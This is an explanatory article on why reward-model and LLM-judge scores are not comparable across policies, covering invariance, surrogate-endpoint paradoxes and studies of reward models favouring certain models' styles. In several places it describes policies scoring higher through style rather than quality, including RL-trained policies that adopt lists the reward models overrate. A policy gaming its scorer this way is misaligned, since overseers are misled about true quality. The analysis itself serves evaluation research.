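# Why one reward model's scores mean different things for outputs from different policies

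## What a score is, and what it would take for it to mean the same everywhere

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's output and returns a score, a single number that rates the output's quality. A judge does a similar job, but it is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. Developers rely on both because the measures of quality they trust more, such as expert ratings, cost too much to collect for every output. When the outputs come from several language models, the same score can represent different levels of quality depending on which model wrote the output, and developers can't detect this from the scores alone.

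### Policies, scorers and trusted labels

Given a prompt x, a language model draws its output y from a probability distribution, π(y | x). Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anything that changes the distribution makes a new policy, including new weights or a new system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses data from three policies built on one Llama model with 70 billion parameters: a helpful one, one with a different system prompt and one that was bad on purpose.

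Reward models grew out of the wish to train systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed splitting the work in two: learn from people's feedback what they want, then train a policy to deliver it. For language models the feedback usually consists of choices. People see two outputs to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that returns a single number r, and adjust the weights until the marked outputs tend to get the higher numbers. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present in this form:

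P(people prefer output 1 to output 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A one-point lead predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and people's choices alone cannot determine where zero lies. Since both outputs answer the same prompt, zero could even lie in a different place for each prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the absolute value of such a reward "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning" and that reading it as a probability requires a further conversion step.

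Some reward models' scores do have a unit. Liu, Xu and colleagues' (2025) survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, also describes models that learn from right-or-wrong labels, whose score is an estimated probability of being correct, and models that learn to reproduce ratings on a scale. A score of 0.8 from either kind is at least meant to describe the output's quality, though it may not be equally accurate for every policy's outputs.

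Judges need no preference data of their own, only a prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made the early case that they work at scale and can give reasons for their grades. It also named verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to favour longer outputs even when they are no better, and self-enhancement bias, its tendency to favour its own outputs. A judge may grade each output on a scale or pick the better of two, and the format affects how much information the judge provides. Landesberg's judge could award anything from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, so two similar outputs to the same prompt tied about two times in three.

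The score stands in for a trusted label, a more expensive measure of quality such as expert ratings, users' votes or unit tests that run a program's code. Many papers call this label the "oracle" or "gold" label. It measures the quality that the score is meant to estimate, but it can be noisy, so one vote on one pair of outputs is weak evidence. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used votes from users who each saw outputs from two anonymous systems. Of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear gap, 8 needed samples of at least 50 votes to reliably show which system was better.

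### Four uses of a score

People put scores to work in four ways that matter here: comparing two policies, ranking several, selecting among outputs, and training.

A recent Amazon project, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), involved both training a policy and comparing policies. The team took a language model through eight stages of training. In the last stage, a publicly available reward model scored the policy's outputs, and the training algorithm made high-scoring outputs more likely. To check whether this stage had helped, the team had a judge compare the policy's outputs from before and after it with those of a fixed older model. On creative-writing prompts, the policy's win rate against the older model rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. Training is more complicated than a single comparison because every update produces a slightly different policy, so the reward model must score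 outputs from a whole series of policies, most of which did not exist when its developers trained it.

Han and Kim had five judges from three companies each compare the same 4,000 pairs of outputs from nine systems, then measured how closely each judge's ranking of the systems matched the ranking from human votes. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they disagree on as many pairs of systems as they agree on. Across the judges, τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Nine systems form 36 pairs, of which the two best judges each reversed 2 and the worst reversed 15.

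Selection is usually best-of-N, which means drawing N outputs to one prompt, scoring them all and keeping the highest. Only the order within the prompt matters, not how good the winner is. That order can be poor even when a scorer looks decent overall. Landesberg tested best-of-4 on 5,000 prompts with a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels across the whole dataset. The judge captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random pick.

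### Three reasons why an average score moves

If a policy's average score rises from 4 to 5 from one month to the next, or if one policy averages 4 and another averages 5, the difference could have three distinct causes.

The prompts may have changed, which can have a large effect. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in judge scores and 81% of the variance in reference labels was between prompts rather than between outputs for the same prompt. An easier batch of prompts would therefore raise the average score with no change in the policy. The large variance between prompts also explains how a judge's correlation can be 0.47 overall but only 0.27 once each prompt's average is removed.

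Reward models with an arbitrary zero make the problem worse. Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over three public collections of preference data:

| Collection | Average score, preferred outputs | Average score, rejected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 |

The rejected outputs in the top row score higher than the preferred outputs in both other rows. Chang and colleagues warn that the scores have no common zero point across datasets and that only comparisons within a row make sense. But the collections differ in output length as well as in prompts. Preferred outputs average 1,055 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the Arena collection and 79 in HH-RLHF, so some of the gap may reflect real quality, and some may reflect a reward model that gives higher scores to long outputs. We can't tell from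 the averages how much each contributes.

Most careful comparisons give every policy the same prompts, so differences between prompts can't explain a change in score. The score may instead have changed because the policy's quality changed, which is what the reward model is meant to detect.

The remaining possibility is that the relation between score and quality changed, even though the prompts are identical. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. A scorer's input includes both the prompt and the output, so using the same prompts fixes only part of the input. One policy may write longer, more confident answers with more headings, and a scorer that rewards these features will rate it higher at the same quality. Leike and colleagues pointed out the general difficulty early on. Machine-learning models typically make meaningful predictions only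 on inputs like those they were trained on, but a reward model has to be accurate on behaviour that the policy has not yet shown. Of the three changes, this one matters for what follows and is the hardest to notice, because it looks exactly like a change in quality on the chart.

### A toy example

Take a reward model that computes

score = 0.5 × quality + 0.5 × style

where style covers whatever the reward model responds to that is not quality. Policy A writes outputs whose style always equals their quality. Policy B writes outputs whose style is always quality plus 2. Each policy answers the same three prompts.

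| Policy | Quality | Style | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 |

For policy A the score equals quality, and for policy B it equals quality plus 1. A score of 3 therefore means quality 3 from A but quality 2 from B. Both policies score 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 2, so they look equal, but A's quality is one point higher on every prompt.

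The reward model ranks each policy's outputs correctly, so testing it on either policy alone would reveal no ordering errors, and best-of-N on B's outputs alone would keep the best one. A's outputs also can't reveal that the reward model counts style. Style and quality are equal in each of them, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1, such as 1 for quality and 0 for style, would give exactly the same scores. Reward models with these different weights would score outputs differently only for a policy like B. A developer who had trained and tested on outputs like A's would have had no reason to prefer one of them to another.

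A calibration is a mapping from scores to expected trusted labels. In the example, the calibration fitted on A's outputs is "quality equals score". A calibration transports to another policy if it is also right on average for that policy's outputs. This one does not transport to B, because it predicts an average quality of 2 for B's outputs and the true average is 1. Being right on average is a fairly weak requirement, since errors at high scores may cancel errors at low ones. For a score to mean the same everywhere in the full sense, the expected quality at each score would have to be the same for every policy.

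Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests that they give to different groups of people. They call a test measurement invariant if people who are equal in the trait get equal scores on average, whatever their group. *Position* (2025), a paper on the use of human tests for AI systems, treats this as necessary for valid comparisons between populations. It also describes a weaker property, metric invariance, under which the score rises with the trait at the same rate in each group but may start from a different point. Policies A and B have only this weaker property. For both, one more point of quality adds one point to the score, but B starts a point higher. The difference between two outputs' scores therefore matches their difference in quality only if they come from the same policy. Testing for bias requires comparing outputs of equal quality, because if B's outputs had scored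 higher than A's, they might have been better.

Measurement invariance means that outputs of equal quality have the same chance of getting each score, whichever policy wrote them. Someone reading a score has to infer quality from it, and if the scorer is noisy, the same score can imply different quality for different policies even when invariance holds and the scorer isn't biased towards any style. Suppose every output has quality 1 or 3, and the scorer returns the right number 80% of the time and the other number 20% of the time for all policies. If 90% of one policy's outputs have quality 3, a score of 3 for that policy is right 97% of the time. If only 10% of another policy's outputs have quality 3, a score of 3 for that policy is right 31% of the time, because most of its 3s go to outputs of quality 1. The average scores, 2.48 and 1.52, still rank the policies correctly, but the gap between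 them is just under 1, while the true gap is 1.6.

### Levels and rankings

How much any of this matters depends on what somebody wants to conclude. A level claim says how good a policy is: its average quality is 2, say, or it clears the threshold for release. A ranking claim says only which policy is better. Write b for a policy's bias, meaning its average score minus its average quality. Then, for any two policies,

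score gap = quality gap + (b of A − b of B)

A claim about A's level requires b of A to be zero, or at least known. A ranking claim requires much less, because a bias that both policies share cancels when we subtract one average score from the other. For example, a scorer that ignores style and adds 5 to everything would give A an average of 7 and B an average of 6. Both levels are wrong by 5, but A's one-point lead is correct. For the same reason, the arbitrary zero of a Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't affect rankings as long as all policies answer the same prompts, because any constant added to the scores for a prompt is the same for every policy.

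Ranking claims can fail when the biases differ. In the toy example, A's bias is 0 and B's is 1, which equals A's lead in quality, so the two policies tie. If B's style were quality plus 3, its bias would be 1.5, its average score would be 2.5, and B would win despite being the worse policy. The order reverses whenever the worse policy's extra bias exceeds the gap in quality, so policies of nearly equal quality are the easiest to misrank, and these are often the ones people most want a scorer to separate.

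Averaging over more prompts shrinks random error but does not change b. Han and Kim's results offer suggestive evidence of this. The judge at the bottom of their table, OpenAI's low-cost model GPT-6 Luna, failed to recover the human verdict reliably on 16 of 23 pairs of systems at any sample size they tried, up to 100 verdicts per pair. It reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on 7 of them. However, they point out that random disagreement at the same rate could have produced similar rank correlations, and that a ranking of nine systems is too coarse to tell the difference. Detecting a bias that varies by policy requires comparing scores with trusted labels separately for each policy or family of policies.

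## What theory says about comparing scores across policies

A reward model can develop a bias that varies by policy even if no one mislabels any outputs. People's choices between outputs determine only some of the model's properties. The properties they leave undetermined may have no effect on the scores of one policy's outputs and a large effect on the scores of another's.

### What preference data leave open

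Training a Bradley–Terry reward model means finding the scores that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt x with a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the loss, which training tries to lower, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts a lead in score into a probability. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred output leads by one point, 0.69 when the two outputs tie and 1.31 when the preferred output trails by one point.

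*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any amount C(x) to every score for prompt x leaves this loss unchanged, so each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. These constants cancel when we compare the average scores of policies A and B on the same prompts. When the policies answer different prompts, the gap between their average scores also includes the gap between their average values of C. Suppose C is 0 for cooking questions and 4 for programming questions. If 80% of A's prompts and 20% of B's are about programming, and the rest are about cooking, A's average score will be 2.4 points higher even if their answers are equally good.

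Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) conclude in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, language models or reward models, because Bradley–Terry training captures only relative preferences within a prompt. The free constant supports this conclusion for prompts, and for reward models, which may each end up with a different C. It doesn't support it for language models that answer the same prompts, so any problem comparing their scores must have another cause.

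Developers can remove the freedom in where zero lies. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the pair's midpoint towards zero. They wanted to combine several reward models, and a median of scores with different zeros would be meaningless. With this penalty, however, zero lies roughly halfway between the two outputs that people happened to compare on each prompt, so it still isn't a fixed level of quality. Training on ratings of single outputs does better, because a rating contains information about the level of quality as well as the difference between outputs.

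A neural network also doesn't set C separately for each prompt. It computes all scores from one set of weights, so a new prompt's level depends on what the network learned from other prompts and may carry real information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this with six reward models on HelpSteer, where people rated outputs from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They pooled the outputs to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. Then they subtracted from each score the reward model's average for other outputs to the same prompt, and repeated the selection. The subtraction removes the prompt's level but preserves the order within each prompt. The average rating of the selected outputs fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models, so the levels had been improving the selection.

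On another collection, HelpSteer2, the score levels look less trustworthy. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores, but almost none of the variance in human ratings. For five of the six, a score threshold that kept 30% of outputs on one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. Tests that only check how a model orders outputs for the same prompt can't detect this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At the larger size, the model trained without it ordered slightly more pairs correctly than the model trained with it (76.1% against 75.3%), but selected outputs that people had rated 0.12 points lower.

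### Comparisons that cross policies

The toy reward model described earlier, with score = 0.5 × quality + 0.5 × style, gives policy B one point too many even when the prompts are identical. To see how training could produce it, write the formula with an open weight w:

score = w × quality + (1 − w) × style

A's outputs get the same scores whatever the value of w, so no amount of data from A alone can distinguish the correct weight (w = 1) from the toy model's (w = 0.5).

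Comparing two of B's outputs would not help either. B's style is always quality plus 2, so its outputs score quality + 2(1 − w). The 2(1 − w) is the same for all of them, so it cancels in the comparison. Only comparing an output from A with one from B can reveal the error.

Suppose an output from A has quality 2 and style 2, and one from B has quality 1 and style 3. A's output scores 2 for every w and B's scores 3 − 2w, so A's lead is 2w − 1. At w = 0.5 the outputs tie, and the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If a trusted label puts A's output one point ahead, w must be 1. A single vote for A would be much weaker evidence, because its probability is 50% if w = 0.5 and only 73% if w = 1. Developers who rely on votes would need many such comparisons.

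Statisticians describe the general condition with a graph in which each item is a point and each comparison is a line between two points. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review, fixing one constant determines all the scores if the graph is connected, meaning a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. If the graph is in separate pieces, each has its own free constant. Outputs to different prompts lie in separate pieces, so each prompt x has its own constant, C(x). If people compare A's outputs only with A's and B's only with B's, the two policies' outputs lie in separate pieces even on the same prompt, and the constants no longer cancel when one policy's scores are subtracted from the other's.

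A reward model can still score outputs from both policies, because it generalises from features of the text. However, *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the reward model's comparisons are meaningful only between outputs or features linked by similar comparisons in the training data. Some widely used datasets lack such links between policies. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on dialogue data in which one 52-billion-parameter language model had written the outputs, then applied them to outputs from a different model.

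Labels that compare outputs from different policies expose a bias towards style only if the labellers don't share it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who partly fall back on defaults, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. Such defaults can bias Bradley–Terry scores without making them fit people's choices any worse. The scores can represent those choices exactly only if the preferences are consistent around every cycle. For example, if the log-odds of choosing output 1 over output 2 are 1, and those of 2 over 3 are also 1, then those of 1 over 3 must be 2. A preference that adds a fixed bonus to each familiar-looking output meets this condition. The scores then fit people's choices perfectly but still rank the worse output higher whenever its advantage in bonus exceeds the difference in quality that people noticed.

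### Reward models that agree until the outputs change

Real reward models have far more than one open weight. To study how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues trained many reward models that should have been interchangeable. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each task's preference data, using a different seed each time, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

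On new pairs from the same data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The researchers then used each reward model for best-of-N selection and had the others score the outputs it had chosen. Best-of-N counts as a change of policy, since it changes the distribution of outputs. The average scores for the largest models were:

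| Summaries drawn per prompt | Scored by the model that chose them | By models with the same pretraining seed | By models with other pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Some of the gap between the first column of scores and the others is unavoidable, because picking the highest of 64 scores favours outputs that the model overrates by chance. The gap between the last two columns has a different explanation, because neither group of models helped choose the outputs. The models that shared a pretraining seed with the model that chose them still gave them higher scores than the other group did, so they must have shared some of its idiosyncrasies. Two reward models with the same pretraining seed picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for two with different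 seeds.

Reinforcement learning moves a policy further from its starting point than best-of-N does, and theorists have proved that reward estimates can become statistically inconsistent as a policy moves. In the T5 experiments, the reward models' rankings of a policy's outputs agreed less with one another as training went on, especially when the penalty for leaving the starting policy was weak. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the preference data don't determine how a reward model should score outputs unlike those in the data.

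The free constant can't explain the disagreement, because it doesn't affect rankings within a prompt. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) similarly found that the scores of ten reward models, trained separately from one small Gemma model, differed by more than a constant shift. Where preference data leaves gaps, scores seem to depend partly on what the network learned before reward training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models trained on the same preference data with the same settings, but from different base models, kept value differences traceable to those base models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models lean slightly towards the outputs of their own base model.

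Disagreement between reward models reveals some of their errors, but not the ones they share. On the dialogue task, policies trained with reinforcement learning against three of five reward models, and against the average of all five, produced lists in about half of their outputs. Lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected outputs in the preference data. The data therefore gave little reason to reward lists, and several reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically why averaging can't fix this. As the number of reward models grows, their independent errors cancel, but training converges on the policy that is best under their average, which still contains their shared bias.

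### Two meanings of "the same score"

"The same" has two meanings here, and a noisy scorer can't generally satisfy both when policies differ in quality.

Measurement invariance concerns how quality relates to score. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) defines it as F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), meaning that the distribution of the test score X at a given level of the trait ξ does not depend on the group g.

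Prediction invariance means that outputs with equal scores have equal expected quality, whichever policy wrote them. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, trace this idea to an influential 1968 definition of test bias. They write that well into the 1990s, psychologists apparently thought prediction invariance was the same, or nearly the same, as measurement invariance.

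An example with no bias shows the difference. Suppose that

score = quality + noise

where the noise averages zero and has variance 1 for all outputs. Quality also has variance 1 within each policy, and both quality and noise follow a normal distribution. The weaker policy's average quality is 0 and the stronger policy's is 2. Measurement invariance holds, and the average scores, 0 and 2, are exactly right.

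Consider an output that scores 2. For the weaker policy this is unusually high, and unusually high scores tend to combine good quality with lucky noise. Quality and noise vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the distance from the policy's mean. The output's expected quality is therefore 1. For the stronger policy a score of 2 is ordinary, and the expected quality is 2. In general,

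expected quality = ρ × score + (1 − ρ) × the policy's mean quality

where ρ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality, here one half. The policy's mean drops out only if ρ is 1, which means no noise, or if the policies have equal means. With a noisy score and unequal policies, measurement invariance thus rules out prediction invariance.

Replacing each score with the expected quality from this formula would restore prediction invariance but break measurement invariance. An output of true quality 1 would then receive 0.5 on average if the weaker policy wrote it and 1.5 if the stronger one did. Borsboom and colleagues cite a proof by Roger Millsap that, in a standard model of test scores, the two properties can't both hold when the groups differ in the trait, except in a few esoteric situations.

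Pass marks have the same problem. If outputs pass when they score at least 1 and deserve to pass when their quality is at least 1, then 93% of the stronger policy's passing outputs deserve to pass, but only 45% of the weaker policy's do. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects some of Borsboom and colleagues' results on pass marks and extends them well beyond the normal distribution. In this more general setting too, if two groups differ only in their mean, a pass is more reliable evidence of quality in the group with the higher mean.

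Calibrating scores on one policy can also make them less accurate for another. In the example, the raw scores are right on average for both policies, and the best calibration for the weaker policy is "quality equals half the score". Applied to the stronger policy, this calibration predicts an average quality of 1 when the true average is 2. Checking whether the prediction errors average zero on the new policy would catch this, but checking the scorer for stylistic bias would not.

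Borsboom and colleagues argue that measurement invariance is the better definition of an unbiased test. For scores of language model outputs, the better definition depends on how the scores are used. Comparing policies by their average scores requires measurement invariance and a scale on which equal steps in quality produce equal steps in score. Without such a scale, the policy with lower average quality can get the higher average score. Suppose a scorer returns the exact quality up to 3 and returns 3 for anything better. A policy whose outputs all have quality 2 averages a score of 2, while a policy with half its outputs at quality 0 and half at quality 5 averages 1.5, even though its average quality is 2.5.

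Choosing between individual outputs from different policies requires prediction invariance instead. In the noisy example, an output from the weaker policy must score 2 points higher than one from the stronger policy to have the same expected quality, so picking the output with the higher score would often select the worse one.

A reward model may sometimes have good reason to respond to signs of which policy wrote an output. If outputs in a certain style have usually been good, a reward model that gives some credit for the style may predict quality better than one that doesn't, even though it violates measurement invariance. But the credit is based on past outputs, so it can mislead when a new policy adopts the style without the quality, as policy B does in the toy example.

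### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate treatments. Trials that wait for deaths or heart attacks are slow and expensive, so researchers look for surrogate endpoints. *Hard, harder, hardest* describes these as outcomes that can be measured soon after treatment and that reliably predict its effect on the outcome of interest. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as tumour progression as a surrogate for death from cancer and CD4 immune cell count as a surrogate for death from AIDS. Similarly, a score is a surrogate for a trusted label, and switching from one policy to another corresponds to the treatment.

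In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal way to validate a surrogate. The surrogate should correlate strongly with the true endpoint and pass a regression test, in which researchers predict the true endpoint from the surrogate and the treatment together. If the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment, the treatment's coefficient is zero. For language models, the equivalent is to predict quality from the score and the identity of the policy. The toy reward model fails this test because B's quality is one point lower than A's at every score. The unbiased scorer in the noisy example also fails, because the stronger policy's expected quality is one point higher at every score. Prentice's test therefore checks for prediction invariance, and a failure may reflect noise as well as bias.

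Even when a marker correlates strongly with health, improving the marker may not improve health. Doctors knew that patients with ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat, were more likely to die of heart disease. One drug reduced the arrhythmias and won approval, but follow-up trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a marker that correlates with better health but still does harm.

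The toy reward model produces the same paradox. If a developer replaces policy A with the version of B whose style is always quality plus 3, the new policy scores higher but is worse. This happens even though the score correlates perfectly with quality within each policy, and at 0.66 when the outputs of both are pooled.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three situations that can lead to the paradox. A treatment may affect the true outcome directly, in the opposite direction to its effect through the surrogate. A factor that researchers haven't accounted for may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients and affect the outcome in others. This last situation could arise in language models if an update polished a policy's answers to most prompts, raising their scores, but introduced factual errors into its answers to a few others.

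The analogy is imperfect because an arrhythmia can kill a patient, whereas a score doesn't cause an output to be good or bad. Landesberg and Narayan, who apply the theory of surrogates to judges, so treat the score and the trusted label as parallel measurements of one output. But the statistical lesson still applies. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a marker can predict which patients will survive even though a treatment's effect on the marker doesn't predict its effect on survival. Researchers therefore also compare whole trials, measuring how much of the variation in treatments' effects on the true endpoint is explained by their effects on the surrogate. For language models, that means checking whether differences in score match differences in quality across many pairs of policies, which a correlation across one policy's outputs can't show.

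A surrogate that does well across trials can still mislead when the effects are small. Suppose that, across many pairs of policies, the gaps in quality and bias are independent and normally distributed around zero, each with a standard deviation of 1. A policy that leads by 0.5 points in score then has a 36% chance of being the worse one. That chance falls to 8% with a lead of 2 points and to 5% with a lead of about 2.3 points.

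## Tests of whether reward models favour the style of particular language models

Preference training can leave a reward model with a bias that varies by policy, but we can't determine from theory whether the reward models in use have such a bias or how large it is. The direct test would be to collect outputs of equal quality from several language models and compare the average score for each model. Equal quality is hard to establish, so most of the evidence comes from indirect tests.

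### Measuring resemblance to a language model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a way to measure style without listing its features. A language model assigns a probability to any text, whoever wrote it. If a text is unusually probable under Llama, it reads, in that sense, like something Llama would write. For an output y to a prompt x, and a language model m, they compute

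s_m = log P_m(y | x) / number of bytes in y

Without the division, long texts would look unlikely just because they are long. A byte is also the same unit for every model, whereas different models split text into tokens differently.

Plain, predictable text is probable under every language model, so a high s_m doesn't show a resemblance to m in particular. Fein and colleagues therefore subtract what is typical of a panel of other models:

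Δs_m = s_m − median of s for the other models

Suppose a 100-byte answer has a log-probability of −60 under one Qwen model and a median of −70 under the others. Its Δs for that model is −0.6 + 0.7 = 0.1 per byte. Over the whole answer the difference is 10, so the text is about 22,000 times more likely under the Qwen model than under the median one.

The study used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and five reward models. Three of the reward models come from the developer Skywork and share a training pipeline but have different base models. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older one built on DeBERTa, a small Microsoft language model. The outputs came from a public dataset in which 24 language models answered prompts from real users. Fein and colleagues took 2,400 prompts with one preferred and one rejected output each, which gave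 4,800 outputs. For every pairing of a reward model with a language model, they then calculated the rank correlation between score and Δs:

| Resemblance to | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
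| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

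Each correlation has an uncertainty of about ±0.02 to ±0.03. The squared correlation is roughly the share of variance in score ranks associated with resemblance, which is about 1% for a typical pairing. For every reward model, at least one language model has a correlation of 0.2 or more in absolute value. Fein and colleagues give the range of these larger correlations as 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variance. This slightly overstates the negative correlations, since the lowest value in the table is −0.23.

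A share of 1% is probably negligible for choosing between two outputs from one policy. It matters more for comparing policies, because a shift in score common to all of a policy's outputs doesn't average out. Suppose a policy's outputs lie, on average, two standard deviations above the mean in their resemblance to some language model. If the relation is linear, a correlation of 0.1 puts the policy's average score 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, and a correlation of 0.25 puts it 0.5 above. This is a bias only if the outputs don't deserve the higher scores.

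### Style, quality and prompts

The correlations don't control for quality. All five reward models have their highest correlation with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, although two of them are built on Llama and one on DeBERTa. The four newer reward models mostly have correlations near or below zero with the old Llama 2 models and the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. Accurate reward models would produce a similar pattern if text that resembles a capable model's writing tends to be better.

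We can work out how strong that tendency would have to be. If resemblance affects the score only through quality, and the relations are linear, then

correlation of score and resemblance = correlation of score and quality × correlation of quality and resemblance

Suppose scores correlate with quality at 0.6. Even if the reward model had no bias, a correlation of 0.17 between quality and resemblance would be enough to produce the typical value of 0.1. Producing 0.25 would take a correlation of 0.42, and producing 0.37, the highest value in the table, would take 0.62, which is harder to believe.

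Quality probably isn't the whole explanation. Gemma-3-12B is the largest of the newer language models in the panel, yet its correlations range only from −0.09 to 0.01. The reward models also disagree about the same texts. Resemblance to Llama-2-7B goes with higher scores from the DeBERTa reward model (0.16) and lower scores from Skywork-Llama-8B (−0.21). If both responded only to quality, the less accurate one would have a correlation closer to zero, but with the same sign, so at least one of them must be responding to something else. DeBERTa is more likely to be doing so, because it gets 26% on the *RewardBench 2* benchmark, where guessing gets about 25%.

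Differences between prompts could also produce correlations, because the calculation pools all 4,800 outputs. For example, a reward model may tend to score answers about programming higher, and one language model may be unusually good at predicting code. Score and resemblance to that language model would then be correlated across prompts, even if resemblance had no effect on the scores of different answers to the same prompt. Pooling can have a large effect. In the same paper, the average absolute correlation between score and length was 0.32 across prompts and 0.10 within them.

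Fein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different type of correlation, with the mean instead of the median, and with scores divided by tokens or characters instead of bytes. They also changed the panel, for instance by dropping Qwen2.5-7B or keeping only newer models, and switched the "thinking" mode of some models on and off. The correlations remained statistically significant, so the result is unlikely to be due to the choice of formula or to one unusual language model. But none of these variants held quality or prompt constant, so they cannot show that reward models reward style for its own sake.

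The dataset would allow a sharper test, because each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected output. If a reward model is biased towards Qwen's style, it should make more mistakes on pairs where the rejected output is the more Qwen-like of the two. Comparing outputs within pairs would control for the prompt, and using the labels would control for at least some of the differences in quality.

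Another test creates the difference in style artificially. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) edits an ordinary answer to exaggerate one feature while preserving the others, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. Reward models and judges preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose one in 60.1%. People may like structure too, so these rates don't prove bias on their own. The paper also compares the models' preferences with people's, and reports miscalibration rates above 50% for vague language and jargon.

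This is much stronger evidence that reward models respond to features other than quality, but the features aren't specific to any language model. Whether they bias scores between policies depends on how the policies differ. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write longer answers. A reward model that overrates structure would therefore tend to overrate Llama's reasoning. Style may also combine many such features. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by removing a single direction from the reward models' internal activations, but they conclude that model style is too entangled with content for the same remedy.

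### Outputs from a reward model's own lineage

Differences in quality are less likely to be mistaken for a style preference if reward models with different base models score the same outputs. If Qwen's outputs are better, every reward model should rank them higher, so only the differences between reward models need another explanation.

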